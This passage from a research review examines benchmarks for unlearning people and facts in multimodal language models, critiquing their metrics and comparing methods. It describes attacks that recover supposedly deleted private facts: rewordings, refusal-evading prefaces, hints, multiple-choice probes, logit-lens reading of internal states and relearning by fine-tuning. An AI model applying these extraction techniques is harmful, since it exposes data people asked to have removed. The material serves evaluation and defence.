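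The scores for retained people suggest a different explanation: in these runs, forgetting one person damaged the whole model more than forgetting five did, so it also left less knowledge of the forgotten person. On Qwen3-VL-2B, attribute access for retained people fell to 61.86% when the model forgot one person but only to 79.48% when it forgot five. On the 4B model, the figures were 68.64% and 93.68%.

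With gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, by contrast, all three Qwen models had lower attribute scores after forgetting five people than after forgetting one, although some of the differences were tiny. Larger requests may leave more information behind with MMUnlearner, but this isn't true of unlearning in general. The results for one person are also noisy, since they include only eight binding questions and nine reconstruction questions.

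### Does unlearning make records easier to link?

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* claims that unlearning can increase a privacy risk. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the three versions of MMUnlearner reduced attribute access from 98.57% to between 32.38% and 41.90%. In the same runs, the score on binding questions rose from 42.50% to between 70.00% and 92.50%. Sun and colleagues interpret this rise as making it easier to confirm that two records belong to the same person.

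Every binding question pairs two records of the same person, so the correct answer is always yes. A model that answers yes more often will score higher, even if it has no information about the records. Sun and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure accuracy on a balanced test, but still use it to argue that the risk has grown.

If unlearning had strengthened the links between the forgotten people's records in particular, the score should rise for them and stay about the same for everyone else. These are the binding scores on Qwen3-VL-2B:

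| Method | Forgotten people (%) | Change (points) | Retained people (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 42.5 | | 34.1 | |
| Gradient difference | 77.5 | +35.0 | 59.1 | +25.0 |
| MMUnlearner, both parts | 85.0 | +42.5 | 74.3 | +40.2 |
| MMUnlearner, language model only | 92.5 | +50.0 | 73.6 | +39.5 |
| MMUnlearner, vision encoder only | 70.0 | +27.5 | 54.3 | +20.2 |

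Most of the rise also appears for the 55 people whom the model wasn't asked to forget. The two groups differ by 2 to 11 points, but a score on the 40 questions about the forgotten people has a standard error of up to 8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A general drift towards answering yes explains most of this result.

Such a tendency can be strong even in untrained models. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it had learned about any of the people. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 75% on the person to forget in the smaller test and 95% on the five people in the larger one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a bias specific to LLaVA, since the other untrained models scored zero, and leave LLaVA's binding scores out of their conclusions. But a model without this bias at the start can acquire it during fine-tuning or unlearning.

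One result does not fit a general drift towards answering yes. When MMUnlearner changed the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B, the binding score rose from 65.0% to 77.5% for the forgotten people but fell from 52.3% to 30.2% for the retained people. The rise is five more correct answers out of 40, which is weak evidence on its own, but the two groups clearly moved in opposite directions. Changing only the vision encoder to forget one person produced a similar split, although the forgotten person's score rose from three to five correct answers out of eight.

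Some binding questions don't require any memory of the person. Someone who has never met Anna can often see that two photographs show the same face, and a model may be able to do the same. Nothing visible connects her face to her fingerprint, so a rise in scores on questions that ask the model to match them would be better evidence of a stored link.

Adding pairs of records from different people, for which the correct answer is no, would settle most of this. A model that always answers yes would get every matched pair right and every mismatched pair wrong, so it would not help anyone link Anna's records. The risk has grown only if unlearning makes the model better at distinguishing matched pairs from mismatched ones.

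## Which attacks do the benchmarks run, and which do they leave out?

An ordinary user could ask any of the questions in IDUnlearn-Bench, including the indirect ones. People with more access to a model can look for forgotten facts in other ways. If the provider shows the probability of each word, they can check whether the model still gives a relatively high probability to an answer it no longer writes. If they can download the weights, they can also read the model's internal states or train it further. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPS*.

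Answers recovered by an attack are evidence of leftover knowledge only if the same attack recovers fewer of them from the reference model, as Yoon and colleagues pointed out for relearning. FIUBench makes this comparison, but most of the other benchmarks don't.

### Rewording the question

FIUBench has two attacks, and the simpler one only requires asking questions. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each forget-set question three times, and they average the exact-match scores:

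$$\text{APE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\text{EM}(a_i, \tilde{q}_{ij})$$

Here $\tilde{q}_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rewording of question $i$, and EM is the exact-match score against the correct answer $a_i$. APE stands for adversarial privacy extraction. The test is mild, since the rewordings for Gina Silva ask for her "complete name" or "entire name" instead of her "full name".

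The rewordings recovered almost nothing extra except after KL minimisation. With the other three unlearning methods, the score rose by at most 1.5 points on either model. With KL minimisation, it rose from 41.2 to 46.8 on LLaVA-Phi and from 4.5 to 11.4 on Llama-3.2-Vision, where it was still below the reference model's 14.3.

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, built a much tougher test, UnLOK-VQA. It has 500 pictures, each with a question that requires outside knowledge. LLaVA-1.5-7B learned the answers in pretraining, and the researchers delete one fact at a time with a small edit to one layer of the language model. An attacker then gets 20 guesses. If $C_i$ is the set of 20 candidate answers for question $i$, and $a_i$ is the deleted answer, the success rate is

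$$\text{AttackSuccess@}20 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i \in C_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Patil and colleagues allow several guesses because an attacker may be able to check them, or may act on all of them.

The attacks vary the question by adding an irrelevant opening, paraphrasing it, or adding a preface to get around refusals. They vary the picture by adding noise, repainting an irrelevant object, or generating a new picture from a description. The combined attack uses the hardest version of each. Against a model edited with gradient ascent, the new picture alone recovered 32.0% of the deleted answers, the new question alone 39.0%, and the two together 45.5%. Against the best of the six deletion methods, the figures were 5.8%, 10.1% and 15.7%, respectively.

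The combined attack was more effective than the new picture alone against all six methods. Its advantage over the new question alone is less certain, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the hardest questions. In a breakdown by difficulty, the new question alone recovered 46.3% after gradient ascent, slightly more than the combined attack, and 14.6% against the best method.

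UnLOK-VQA has no reference model, so it is also unclear how many answers 20 attempts could get from a model that never knew them. Questions about pictures often have short, common answers that a model could guess, so the 15.7% is an upper limit on what the attack recovered from the model's memory.

### Offering options and hints

A model that no longer writes a fact may still recognise it. *OFFSIDE*, the benchmark of football transfer rumours, tests this with multiple-choice questions that list the rumour among four options. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rumours and then applied five unlearning methods. These are three of the results on the forget set. The factuality score comes from GPT-4o, on a scale that is supposed to run from 1 to 10:

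| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Multiple choice | Factuality of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the rumours | 49.4% | 3.67 |
| After learning them | 64.4% | 9.86 |
| After refusal training | 62.9% | 1.59 |
| After KL minimisation | 65.0% | 0.57 |
| After gradient difference | 23.5% | 6.56 |

Refusal training and KL minimisation nearly eliminated correct written answers but barely changed multiple-choice accuracy. *OFFSIDE* concludes that all the methods are vulnerable to multiple-choice prompts, but gradient difference is an exception on this model, where it cut multiple-choice accuracy to 23.5%.

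Part of the surviving accuracy is legitimate. Eight of the 14 questions about each rumour picture cover facts such as the player's height and birth date, which also go with the same player's retained pictures, so a reference model could answer them. The benchmark's selective setting avoids this problem because the model has to forget only the six private facts. In that setting, the 3B model's multiple-choice accuracy on the private facts was 56.5% before unlearning and between 57.2% and 59.6% after each of the five methods, which is better evidence that the model still recognised the rumours.

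Lin and colleagues tested whether hints would help Qwen2.5-VL-3B name three celebrities it was supposed to have forgotten. Before asking for a name, they added a sentence of background. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, it described a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams. After unlearning with RMU, the model named the right person in 46.0% of the test photographs without the hint and 79.3% with it. After SLUG, a method that edits a single layer, the figures were 4.3% and 32.7%. After MMUnlearner, the model named none of the celebrities with or without the hint.

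Hints help any model, since they rule out most of the people it might name, and the original model improved from 77.3% to 89.7% with them. An unlearned model that still knows from text who Ferguson is could also guess his name from a photograph of an older man and a sentence about coaching. Pairing the same hints with photographs of other older men would show how often it makes that guess.

After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model named none of the forgotten people when asked openly, but it still answered yes for 41.0% of their photographs on Lin and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about identity. The correct answer is always yes, as with IDUnlearn-Bench's binding questions. The model was not simply agreeing every time, however, since it answered yes much more often, for 99.3% of photographs, when the people were ones it was meant to retain.

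### Reading the reasoning

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a forgotten fact can appear there even if the final answer omits it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, RMLLMU-Bench, adds written reasoning to MLLMU-Bench's questions. It measures leaks with a score called reasoning information leakage:

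$$\text{RIL} = \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{explicit}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{N_{\text{implicit}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{explicit}}$ is the number of pieces of reasoning that contain the forgotten fact word for word. $N_{\text{implicit}}$ is the number that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flags as implying the fact. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose a model has to forget that someone lives in Japan. If 10 of 100 pieces of reasoning contain "Japan" and Gemini flags 30, the score is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$.

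Because the two tests have equal weight, a trace that only the judge catches counts half as much as one that both catch. A trace that says the person lives in Tokyo therefore counts half as much as one that says "Japan", although it reveals more. The target is probably above zero, since a model that had never learned about Lena Forsberg might still mention Sweden while reasoning about her name.

Li, Yao and colleagues report that models still leaked substantial information in their reasoning after unlearning with methods for multimodal models, while methods for text-only reasoning models badly damaged the ability to reason. Their own method, R-MUSE, adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights could switch it off, as with SGPE.

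### Reading the probabilities

FIUBench's other attack is membership inference with Min-K%, which, as in Kwon and colleagues' test of names, averages only the least likely K% of an answer's tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(a) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a_i \in M}\log p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where $M$ is the set of those tokens. In the sentence "The person in the image was prescribed lipitor during his hospital stay", most of the words are easy to predict from the question. The drug is not. A model that never learned about the patient might give it a probability of 0.1, and one that remembers him might give it 0.9. The test looks at exactly the words on which the two models differ.

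The published scores run from 12.2 to 64.2, whereas the formula can't give a number above zero, so Ma and colleagues presumably converted the results back to probabilities. Refusal training produced the most striking result:

| Model | Exact match | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi, reference model | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-Phi, refusal training | 6.9 | 64.2 |
| LLaVA-Phi, gradient ascent | 14.0 | 13.0 |
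| Llama-3.2-Vision, reference model | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, refusal training | 0.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, gradient ascent | 1.6 | 15.3 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the refusing models still hold the private knowledge, but that follows only if the probabilities belong to the correct answers. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* explains that Min-K% normally scores a given text. A picture has no text to score, so to test whether a model was trained on one, that paper has the model describe the picture and scores the description. The FIUBench paper defines its version on "the generated answer", which suggests that it also scores the model's own words.

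If so, a refusal would score high whenever the model assigned it high probability. A model trained for eight epochs on stock phrases like "I cannot comment on the individual featured in the image" will probably assign high probability to every word of them, whether or not it retains what it learned about Lipitor.

The numbers also fit this reading better. If Ma and colleagues had scored the correct answers, a refusing model should have had a low membership score. It gives high probability to first words like "I" or "Sorry", so "The" would be among the least likely tokens and would pull the score down. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the correct answers, and it cut exact match on Llama-3.2-Vision to 1.6. Yet the resulting model's membership score is slightly higher than the reference model's.

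Ma and colleagues may still be right about refusal training, but for a different reason. Their Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the probabilities that models give to prepared right and wrong answers, and refusal training should lower both. The logarithm of the p-value was −4.7 on LLaVA-Phi and −12.0 on Llama-3.2-Vision, a significant difference from the reference models in each case. Nothing in refusal training would make a model start giving wrong answers a higher probability than right ones, so the most likely cause is leftover knowledge.

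The uncertainty affects FIUBench's ranking of methods. On LLaVA-Phi, refusal training's high membership score lowers its forget quality average by $0.2 \times (64.2 - 12.3) = 10.4$ points. With the reference model's membership score, its average would be 86.4 instead of 76.0, ahead of gradient difference at 80.7. Starting the answer for the model ("The person in the image was prescribed") and comparing the probability it assigns to "lipitor" with the reference model's would give a much clearer result.

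### Looking inside the model

UnLOK-VQA is the only benchmark here that reads internal states. It uses the logit lens, which converts the internal state after a layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. This may reveal an answer that is still present in the middle layers after an edit has changed the model's output. Patil, Hase and Bansal had already used the logit lens to attack text-only models in 2023.

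One attack collects the most likely words at each layer, and another collects words whose probability rises or falls sharply from one layer to the next. A third, based on the change in those changes, did no better. The table shows success rates with 20 guesses, in percent. The first column shows the share of the correct answer's original probability that the edit removed, the kind of measure that would be used in an evaluation without attacks.

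| Deletion method | Drop in answer's probability | Likely words in each layer | Sharp changes between layers | Likely words, after unrelated fine-tuning | New picture and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 96.5 | 77.7 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| Substituting a false answer | 89.5 | 42.3 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 48.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 45.5 |
| Gradient ascent with rewordings | 97.4 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 32.2 |
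| Maximum entropy | 88.3 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 43.1 |
| Head projection | 99.9 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 15.7 |

Training the model to refuse cut the correct answer's probability by 96.5%, but the attacker still found the answer inside the model 93.0% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than FIUBench's that refusal training suppresses knowledge without removing it. The attack searches directly for the right answer, and it finds far less after the other methods.

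Maximum entropy and head projection both work on the model's internal states. Maximum entropy makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next word at several layers. Head projection pushes the correct answer out of the most likely words at those layers. The first attack reads those same words, so head projection's 3.6% on that attack overstates its protection. It still protects much better than the alternatives against the other attacks.

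Attack success also depends on which part of the model is edited. When Patil and colleagues applied head projection to the projector, the combined attack recovered 57.3% of the answers, compared with 15.7% when they applied it to the language model. They conclude that the language model probably stores most of the information. They also found that a 13B model was harder to attack than the 7B one and suggest that larger models may be safer, but they compared only two sizes of one model, using one deletion method, gradient ascent.

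### Training the model further

The most common attack on weights is relearning. Text-only studies still find that it works, even against recent methods. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on TOFU's smallest forget set, compared with 0.59 for gradient ascent. A language-model judge produced these scores, which combine forgetting with answers about retained authors. But one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget set hurt both this method and its closest rival, PDU.

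Several groups have tried relearning with pictures. The experiment by Lin and colleagues covers the most methods. After unlearning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on between 1% and 100% of the photographs of the three forgotten celebrities, using the original model's answers as labels. At 1%, that is about a dozen pictures in all. The table shows how often the model then named the right person in test photographs:

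| Method | Before relearning | 1% of photographs | 10% | 25% | Retained people named, before → after 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3% | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 21.3% → 59.7% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 40.3% → 20.6% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 96.7% | 99.1% → 47.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 86.9% → 87.9% |
| NPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% → 0.0% |

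SLUG and RAZOR, which both edit a few selected parts of the model, stopped resisting the attack after a dozen photographs. MMUnlearner resisted longest, although in IDUnlearn-Bench indirect questions could still recover many facts. NPO appeared to resist only because it had ruined the model's ability to name anyone.

The results at 25% and above are hard to interpret because the labels contain the celebrities' names, so the fine-tuning teaches the model the link between face and name that it was supposed to have lost. With HFRU, which retrains only the vision encoder, the share of retained people the model could name fell from 99.1% to 47.0% after fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had started to give the three new names to everyone. Lin and colleagues have no control to separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They could have trained the original model on a dozen labelled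 photographs each of people it doesn't know, and checked whether it learned to name them as quickly. I doubt it would reach 87%, so the results for SLUG and RAZOR at 1% probably reflect surviving knowledge.

The same problem weakens the relearning result in *OFFSIDE*. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on one new picture per player, with corrected transfer facts. The factuality score for the forgotten rumours then rose from 0.57 to 4.55 in the model unlearned with KL minimisation, and from 1.59 to 8.23 in the one unlearned with refusal training. *OFFSIDE* concludes that the methods had only concealed the rumours.

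But the new pictures come with the same eight shared facts, so the fine-tuning teaches 8 of the 14 answers again. Suppose a model got those eight fully right and did only as well on the other six as the model that had never seen the rumours, at 3.67. It would average

$$\frac{8 \times 10 + 6 \times 3.67}{14} = 7.3$$

The score after KL minimisation is well below this, so it doesn't show that the model recovered the rumours. The other four methods end between 7.87 and 8.49, so recovered rumours account for perhaps a point of those scores. Scoring only the six private facts after relearning would have shown whether the models recovered them.

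*POPS* tests the case where the attacker has none of the forget set, and Li, Zhu and colleagues report 82% recovery on MLLMU-Bench. The attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy from 40.2% to 42.9%, compared with 43.5% for the model trained on the original data, so it recovered 2.7 of 3.3 points. With a forget set of 25 people and ten multiple-choice questions each, 2.7 points would be about seven answers. The result mostly shows how little the methods had removed from MLLMU-Bench before the attack.

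Fine-tuning on unrelated material gives mixed results. In UnLOK-VQA, it made the deleted answers easier to find in the internal states after every deletion method (see the table in the previous subsection). Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the celebrities, and the names did not come back. Both findings can be true, because Lin and colleagues only looked at what the model wrote. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the format of the questions decided whether text-only models recovered their answers, but neither experiment varied the format.

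Some methods may resist relearning better. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that after a model unlearned with its own method was fine-tuned on 20% of the forgotten visual data, accuracy on picture questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, several methods looked safe with a 10% relearning set but failed with a 25% one, so a test with a single small set is weak evidence of how hard the knowledge is to recover.

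### Rounding the weights and altering the picture

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer digits, usually to save memory, and it can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose a method changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and the compressed model keeps one decimal place. Both values become 0.4, so the change disappears. The risk should be greatest for methods that make small changes to protect other knowledge. None of the benchmarks in the table below tests for it, although the test requires no training and no private data.

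Attacks on the picture are also rare. UnLOK-VQA adds random noise to its pictures, which recovered 29.6% of the answers after gradient ascent, nearly as many as an entirely new picture did (32.0%). An attacker with the model's weights could instead search for the small change to a picture that best recovers the answer. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, describes an attack that uses perturbation noise to get around unlearning, and notes that researchers have studied multimodal unlearning far less than text-only unlearning.

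### What each benchmark runs

The table lists the attacks in each benchmark's standard evaluation, and a dash means it has none of that type. The table omits the truth ratio because that metric compares models and doesn't try to recover an answer.

| Benchmark | Asking differently | Reading probabilities | Inspecting internal states | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIUBench, Ma and colleagues | Three rewordings | Min-K% | — | — |
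| UnLOK-VQA, Patil and colleagues | New pictures, new questions, both together | — | Logit lens, three versions | Fine-tuning on unrelated data |
| *OFFSIDE* | Rumour among four options | — | — | Relearning with corrected facts |
| Celebrity test, Lin and colleagues | Rewordings, yes-or-no questions, hints | — | — | Relearning on forgotten people; unrelated pictures |
| RMLLMU-Bench, Li, Yao and colleagues | Written reasoning | — | — | — |
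| ReMem, Kwon and colleagues | New pictures and question templates | Ranking of candidate answers | — | — |
| IDUnlearn-Bench, Sun and colleagues | Indirect questions | — | — | — |
| MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues | New poses and wordings | — | — | — |
| PEBench, Xu and colleagues | Held-out pictures | — | — | — |
| CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues | — | — | — | — |

UnLOK-VQA runs the widest range of attacks, but it has no reference model that never saw the facts to be forgotten, because those facts come from pretraining. FIUBench has such a model for each of its two base models but runs only two attacks. Running UnLOK-VQA's logit-lens and fine-tuning attacks on FIUBench's models would take little compute compared with the learning stage, and it would show how many of the recovered answers a model could have produced without having seen the data to be forgotten.

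## What do the tests of side effects catch?

Attacks test for knowledge that unlearning left behind. Benchmarks also check whether a method removed too much, by asking about invented people outside the forget set, whom the model should still know, then about real celebrities, and finally by running general tests of image understanding. Each of these is further from the forget set than the last, and damage to one often doesn't show up in tests of the next.

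### Three rings

PEBench tests for all three kinds of side effects. Xu and colleagues made LLaVA forget the names of 20 of their 200 invented people, then asked it to name the other 180, as well as real people such as famous singers. They also ran POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture.

| Model | Other invented people named (%) | Real people named (%) | POPE (%) |
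|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 97.5 | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Gradient difference | 21.5 | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| SIU, the method introduced with MMUBench | 10.4 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| DPO | 8.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| KL minimisation | 5.0 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Refusal training | 4.1 | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| Reference model | 96.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |

All six methods scored at least 98.9% for forgetting, but they did so by making the model forget almost every invented person. A researcher who looked only at POPE would see a loss of seven to nine points. Half of POPE's correct answers are yes, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. This makes the loss somewhat larger than it looks, but it is still small compared with a drop from 97.5% to 4%.

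Questions about the other invented people are the most sensitive test of side effects because the model learned about these people in the same fine-tuning and from similar questions. Accuracy on them drops most when a method simply undoes the fine-tuning, which counts as harmless in Chew and colleagues' proof. But the invented people are too isolated for this test to show whether forgetting one of them damages facts about that person's family or employer.

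Questions about celebrities test knowledge from pretraining. In MLLMU-Bench, though, LLaVA did badly on the fill-in-the-blank questions about them even before unlearning, so its score had little room to fall. Celebrities are also unusually well documented, so facts about them are probably harder to erase than facts about obscure people.

The questions in MMBench, MME and POPE are mostly about what is visible in a picture. These benchmarks catch a model that can no longer read images or write answers. Few of the questions require knowledge of a particular person, so a model can lose thousands of biographical facts without its score changing much.

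Scores on the retain set are also less informative if the unlearning method trained on the same examples, because they then measure whether the model still knows what it has just practiced. This practice probably explains why, in GEMMU, refusal training more than doubled one of LLaVA's scores on the concepts it was meant to keep. Testing on held-out examples of the retained people avoids part of this problem, but training on one fact about a person may still help the model retain other facts about them. The cleanest test uses people whom the method never trained on during unlearning.

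### A person and an event in the same picture

PEBench also tests whether forgetting one part of a picture damages the model's answers about the rest, since each picture shows a person at an event. After making the model forget people, Xu and colleagues asked it to describe the events in the same pictures, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.98 to an average of 0.88. After making it forget events, they asked who was in the pictures, and accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 84.5%. The reference models scored 0.99 and 100%, so forgetting does not require these losses.

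The 84.5% average includes refusal training, which kept 98.9% of the names but barely made the model forget the events. GPT-4 rated the model's event descriptions at 0.21, up from 0.18 at the start, on a scale where 0 matches the original description and 1 matches the reference model's. The other five methods scored 0.43 to 0.58 and kept 78.5% to 84.5% of the names.

Sharing a picture may not be the cause of this damage. Gradient ascent harms models in general, so the model might have named people just as badly in pictures of other events. PEBench could settle this, since each person also appears in the 35 scenes that the model should keep. If the model named the same people much better in those scenes, sharing a picture would be the cause. Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also interpret their results in two ways, calling the effect on other concepts a neglected problem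 in one place and evidence that people and events are fairly separate in another.

Forgetting people and events at once was harder. Gradient difference made the model forget 98.9% of the names when people were the only target, but 55.0% when it also had to forget events. With KL minimisation, the figure fell from 100% to 36.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute part of this to an imbalance, because each event comes with pictures of all 200 people. Their remedy gives names more weight than events and feeds in the event data gradually. With gradient difference, it raised forgetting of names from 55.0% to 63.5% but also did more damage, as the share of other invented people the model could name fell from 39.7% to 28.3%.

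### Forgetting some facts about a person and keeping others

Most benchmarks ask a model to forget everything about a person, but real requests are often narrower. Someone might want a model to stop mentioning an old illness but go on describing their career. The facts to keep are then closely related to the facts to forget, because both are about the same person.

*PPU-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests this with 500 public figures. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the facts in their Wikipedia articles into basic, normal and sensitive, and wrote questions about them. The sensitive facts about Stephen King, for example, include his addiction in the 1980s and being hit by a van in 1999. The researchers dropped questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered poorly, leaving 12,167 picture questions and the same number of name questions.

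The benchmark has three settings:

- **Complete:** the model must forget everything about 5, 15 or 30% of the people.
- **Selective:** the model must forget the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest.
- **Personalised:** the facts to forget vary from person to person. Three language models each play the part of the public figure and choose what to delete, and a fact goes if at least two of them choose it. Of 24 facts about Jimi Hendrix, GPT-5.4-mini chose nine, Gemini seven and Claude six.

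The researchers acknowledge that role-play can't fully replace the wishes of real people. It does produce requests that no fixed category describes, which is what makes the setting difficult. These are the multiple-choice results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent, before and after gradient difference:

| Setting | Facts to forget, by picture | Facts to forget, by name | Facts to keep, by picture | Facts to keep, by name | MMBench |
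|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (30% of people) | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 62.7 | 62.3 → 64.6 | 90.1 → 86.2 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 65.4 | 90.1 → 84.2 |
| Personalised | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 | 61.2 → 64.8 | 63.1 → 65.5 | 90.1 → 89.7 |

In the complete setting, the method cut only the link from the picture to the person. The very low 14.0% is less suspicious here than in GEMMU because one of the four options is "I don't know" or "None of the above", which a model that had never heard of the person might well pick.

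In the selective setting, the model forgot by both routes and its scores on the facts to keep went up, but its MMBench score fell by six points. The rise is a sign of rehearsal, because gradient difference trains on the material to keep. On Gemma3-12B, accuracy on the facts to keep rose from 60.7% to 61.7% by picture, while MMBench fell from 82.5% to 62.4%. The retain set missed this damage, unlike in PEBench, where the general test missed most of the damage.

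In the selective setting, the model must forget the same kinds of facts about everyone, so it could comply by refusing to discuss anyone's illnesses or legal troubles. The retain scores would also miss this refusal, because they include no sensitive facts that the model should keep. That shortcut doesn't work in the personalised setting, which may be why gradient difference removed so little there. NPO removed more, cutting accuracy by picture on the facts to forget from 62.5% to 40.8%, but accuracy on the facts to keep fell from 61.2% to 47.7%.

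The researchers propose an extra loss term, Boundary-Aware Optimization (BAO), that compares facts about the same person:

$$L_{\text{boundary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a fact to forget, $r$ is a fact to keep about the same person, and $\ell$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. The penalty disappears once $\ell(f)$ exceeds $\ell(r)$ by the margin $m$. With $m = 1.5$, a typical token in the forgotten answer must be less than about a quarter as likely as one in the retained answer to avoid the penalty ($e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$).

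Adding BAO to gradient difference on Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on the facts to forget to 23.5% by picture and 32.3% by name. Accuracy on the facts to keep stayed within a point of its original level, and the MMBench score was 89.8%. This is the best personalised result in the benchmark. The researchers also credit BAO with repairing the general ability of Gemma3-12B after MMUnlearner, because its MMBench score rose from 55.1% to 82.0%. That claim is doubtful, because their main results give 80.9%, not 55.1%, for what seems to be the same run, and every other score is identical.

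### When requests keep arriving

The 2024 benchmarks make one unlearning request, usually for 1 to 15% of the people, and then measure the damage. A company would receive requests for years, and each would change a model that earlier requests had changed. Kawakami and colleagues had already seen five requests in a row ruin a model, and two benchmarks from 2026 test longer or more varied sequences.

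For *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people and gave each a medical report or an employment contract, stored as a document image. Susan Johnson's medical report, for example, prescribes doxycycline. Some questions come with a copy of the document in which the relevant field is blank, so the model has to remember the answer. After a learning stage, the model receives 100 requests, each to forget seven people. These are the results on picture questions for Qwen2-VL-7B, in percent. VQAv2 is a general test of questions about everyday pictures.

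| Requests so far | Gradient difference: forget | Retain | VQAv2 | MMUnlearner: forget | Retain | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–91 | 88–89 | 76.8 | 88–91 | 88–89 | 76.8 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 65.8 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 68.0 |

The first ten requests together cover 7% of the people, about the size of a single request in the older benchmarks. After these, gradient difference had already lowered the model's scores by 17 points on the retained people and 22 on VQAv2. Gradient ascent and NPO had broken the model completely.

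After 50 requests, MMUnlearner had lowered the VQAv2 score by only 2.5 points, but the model had lost nearly half of its knowledge about the retained people. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the reverse. After 100 requests with MMUnlearner, it still answered 57.3% of the retained picture questions correctly, compared with 67.2% originally, while its VQAv2 score fell from 69.3% to 12.1%. Either test alone would therefore have missed the larger loss in one of the two models.

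Wang, Mei and colleagues also measure whether forgotten facts come back. After every ten requests they test the model on everyone it has forgotten so far, recording any rise in accuracy since the previous check as "forgetting rebound". For MMUnlearner the average rebound was 1.95 points over 50 requests and 5.45 over 100. The score has two weaknesses. Falls count as zero, so random fluctuations increase it even if no facts return over time. The group also grows at every check, so a rise could come from new members whom the model forgot less thoroughly. Their plots of the first seven people alone are better evidence, and they show partial recoveries after earlier falls for both KL minimisation and MMUnlearner.

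### What breaks first?

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses 127 real entities instead of invented people. They fall into nine classes: animals, astronomy, buildings, cartoons, companies, films, people, plants and television series. The benchmark includes only questions that both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.6 answered correctly. The model then receives four requests, each to forget 17 to 20 entities. The first is to forget 15 animals and five bodies in the solar system while keeping 12 plants.

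GPT-4o scores the answers from 0 to 1. For forget quality, a clear refusal scores 1, while correct answers, invented answers and gibberish all score 0. The table shows results for the first unlearning request on LLaVA-7B as later requests arrive, and the last column for each method gives the scores after all four requests. TruthfulQA is a text-only test of general questions, and the model scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on it before unlearning.

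| Method | Score | After 1 request | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget quality | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Retained plants | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Forget quality | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Retained plants | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
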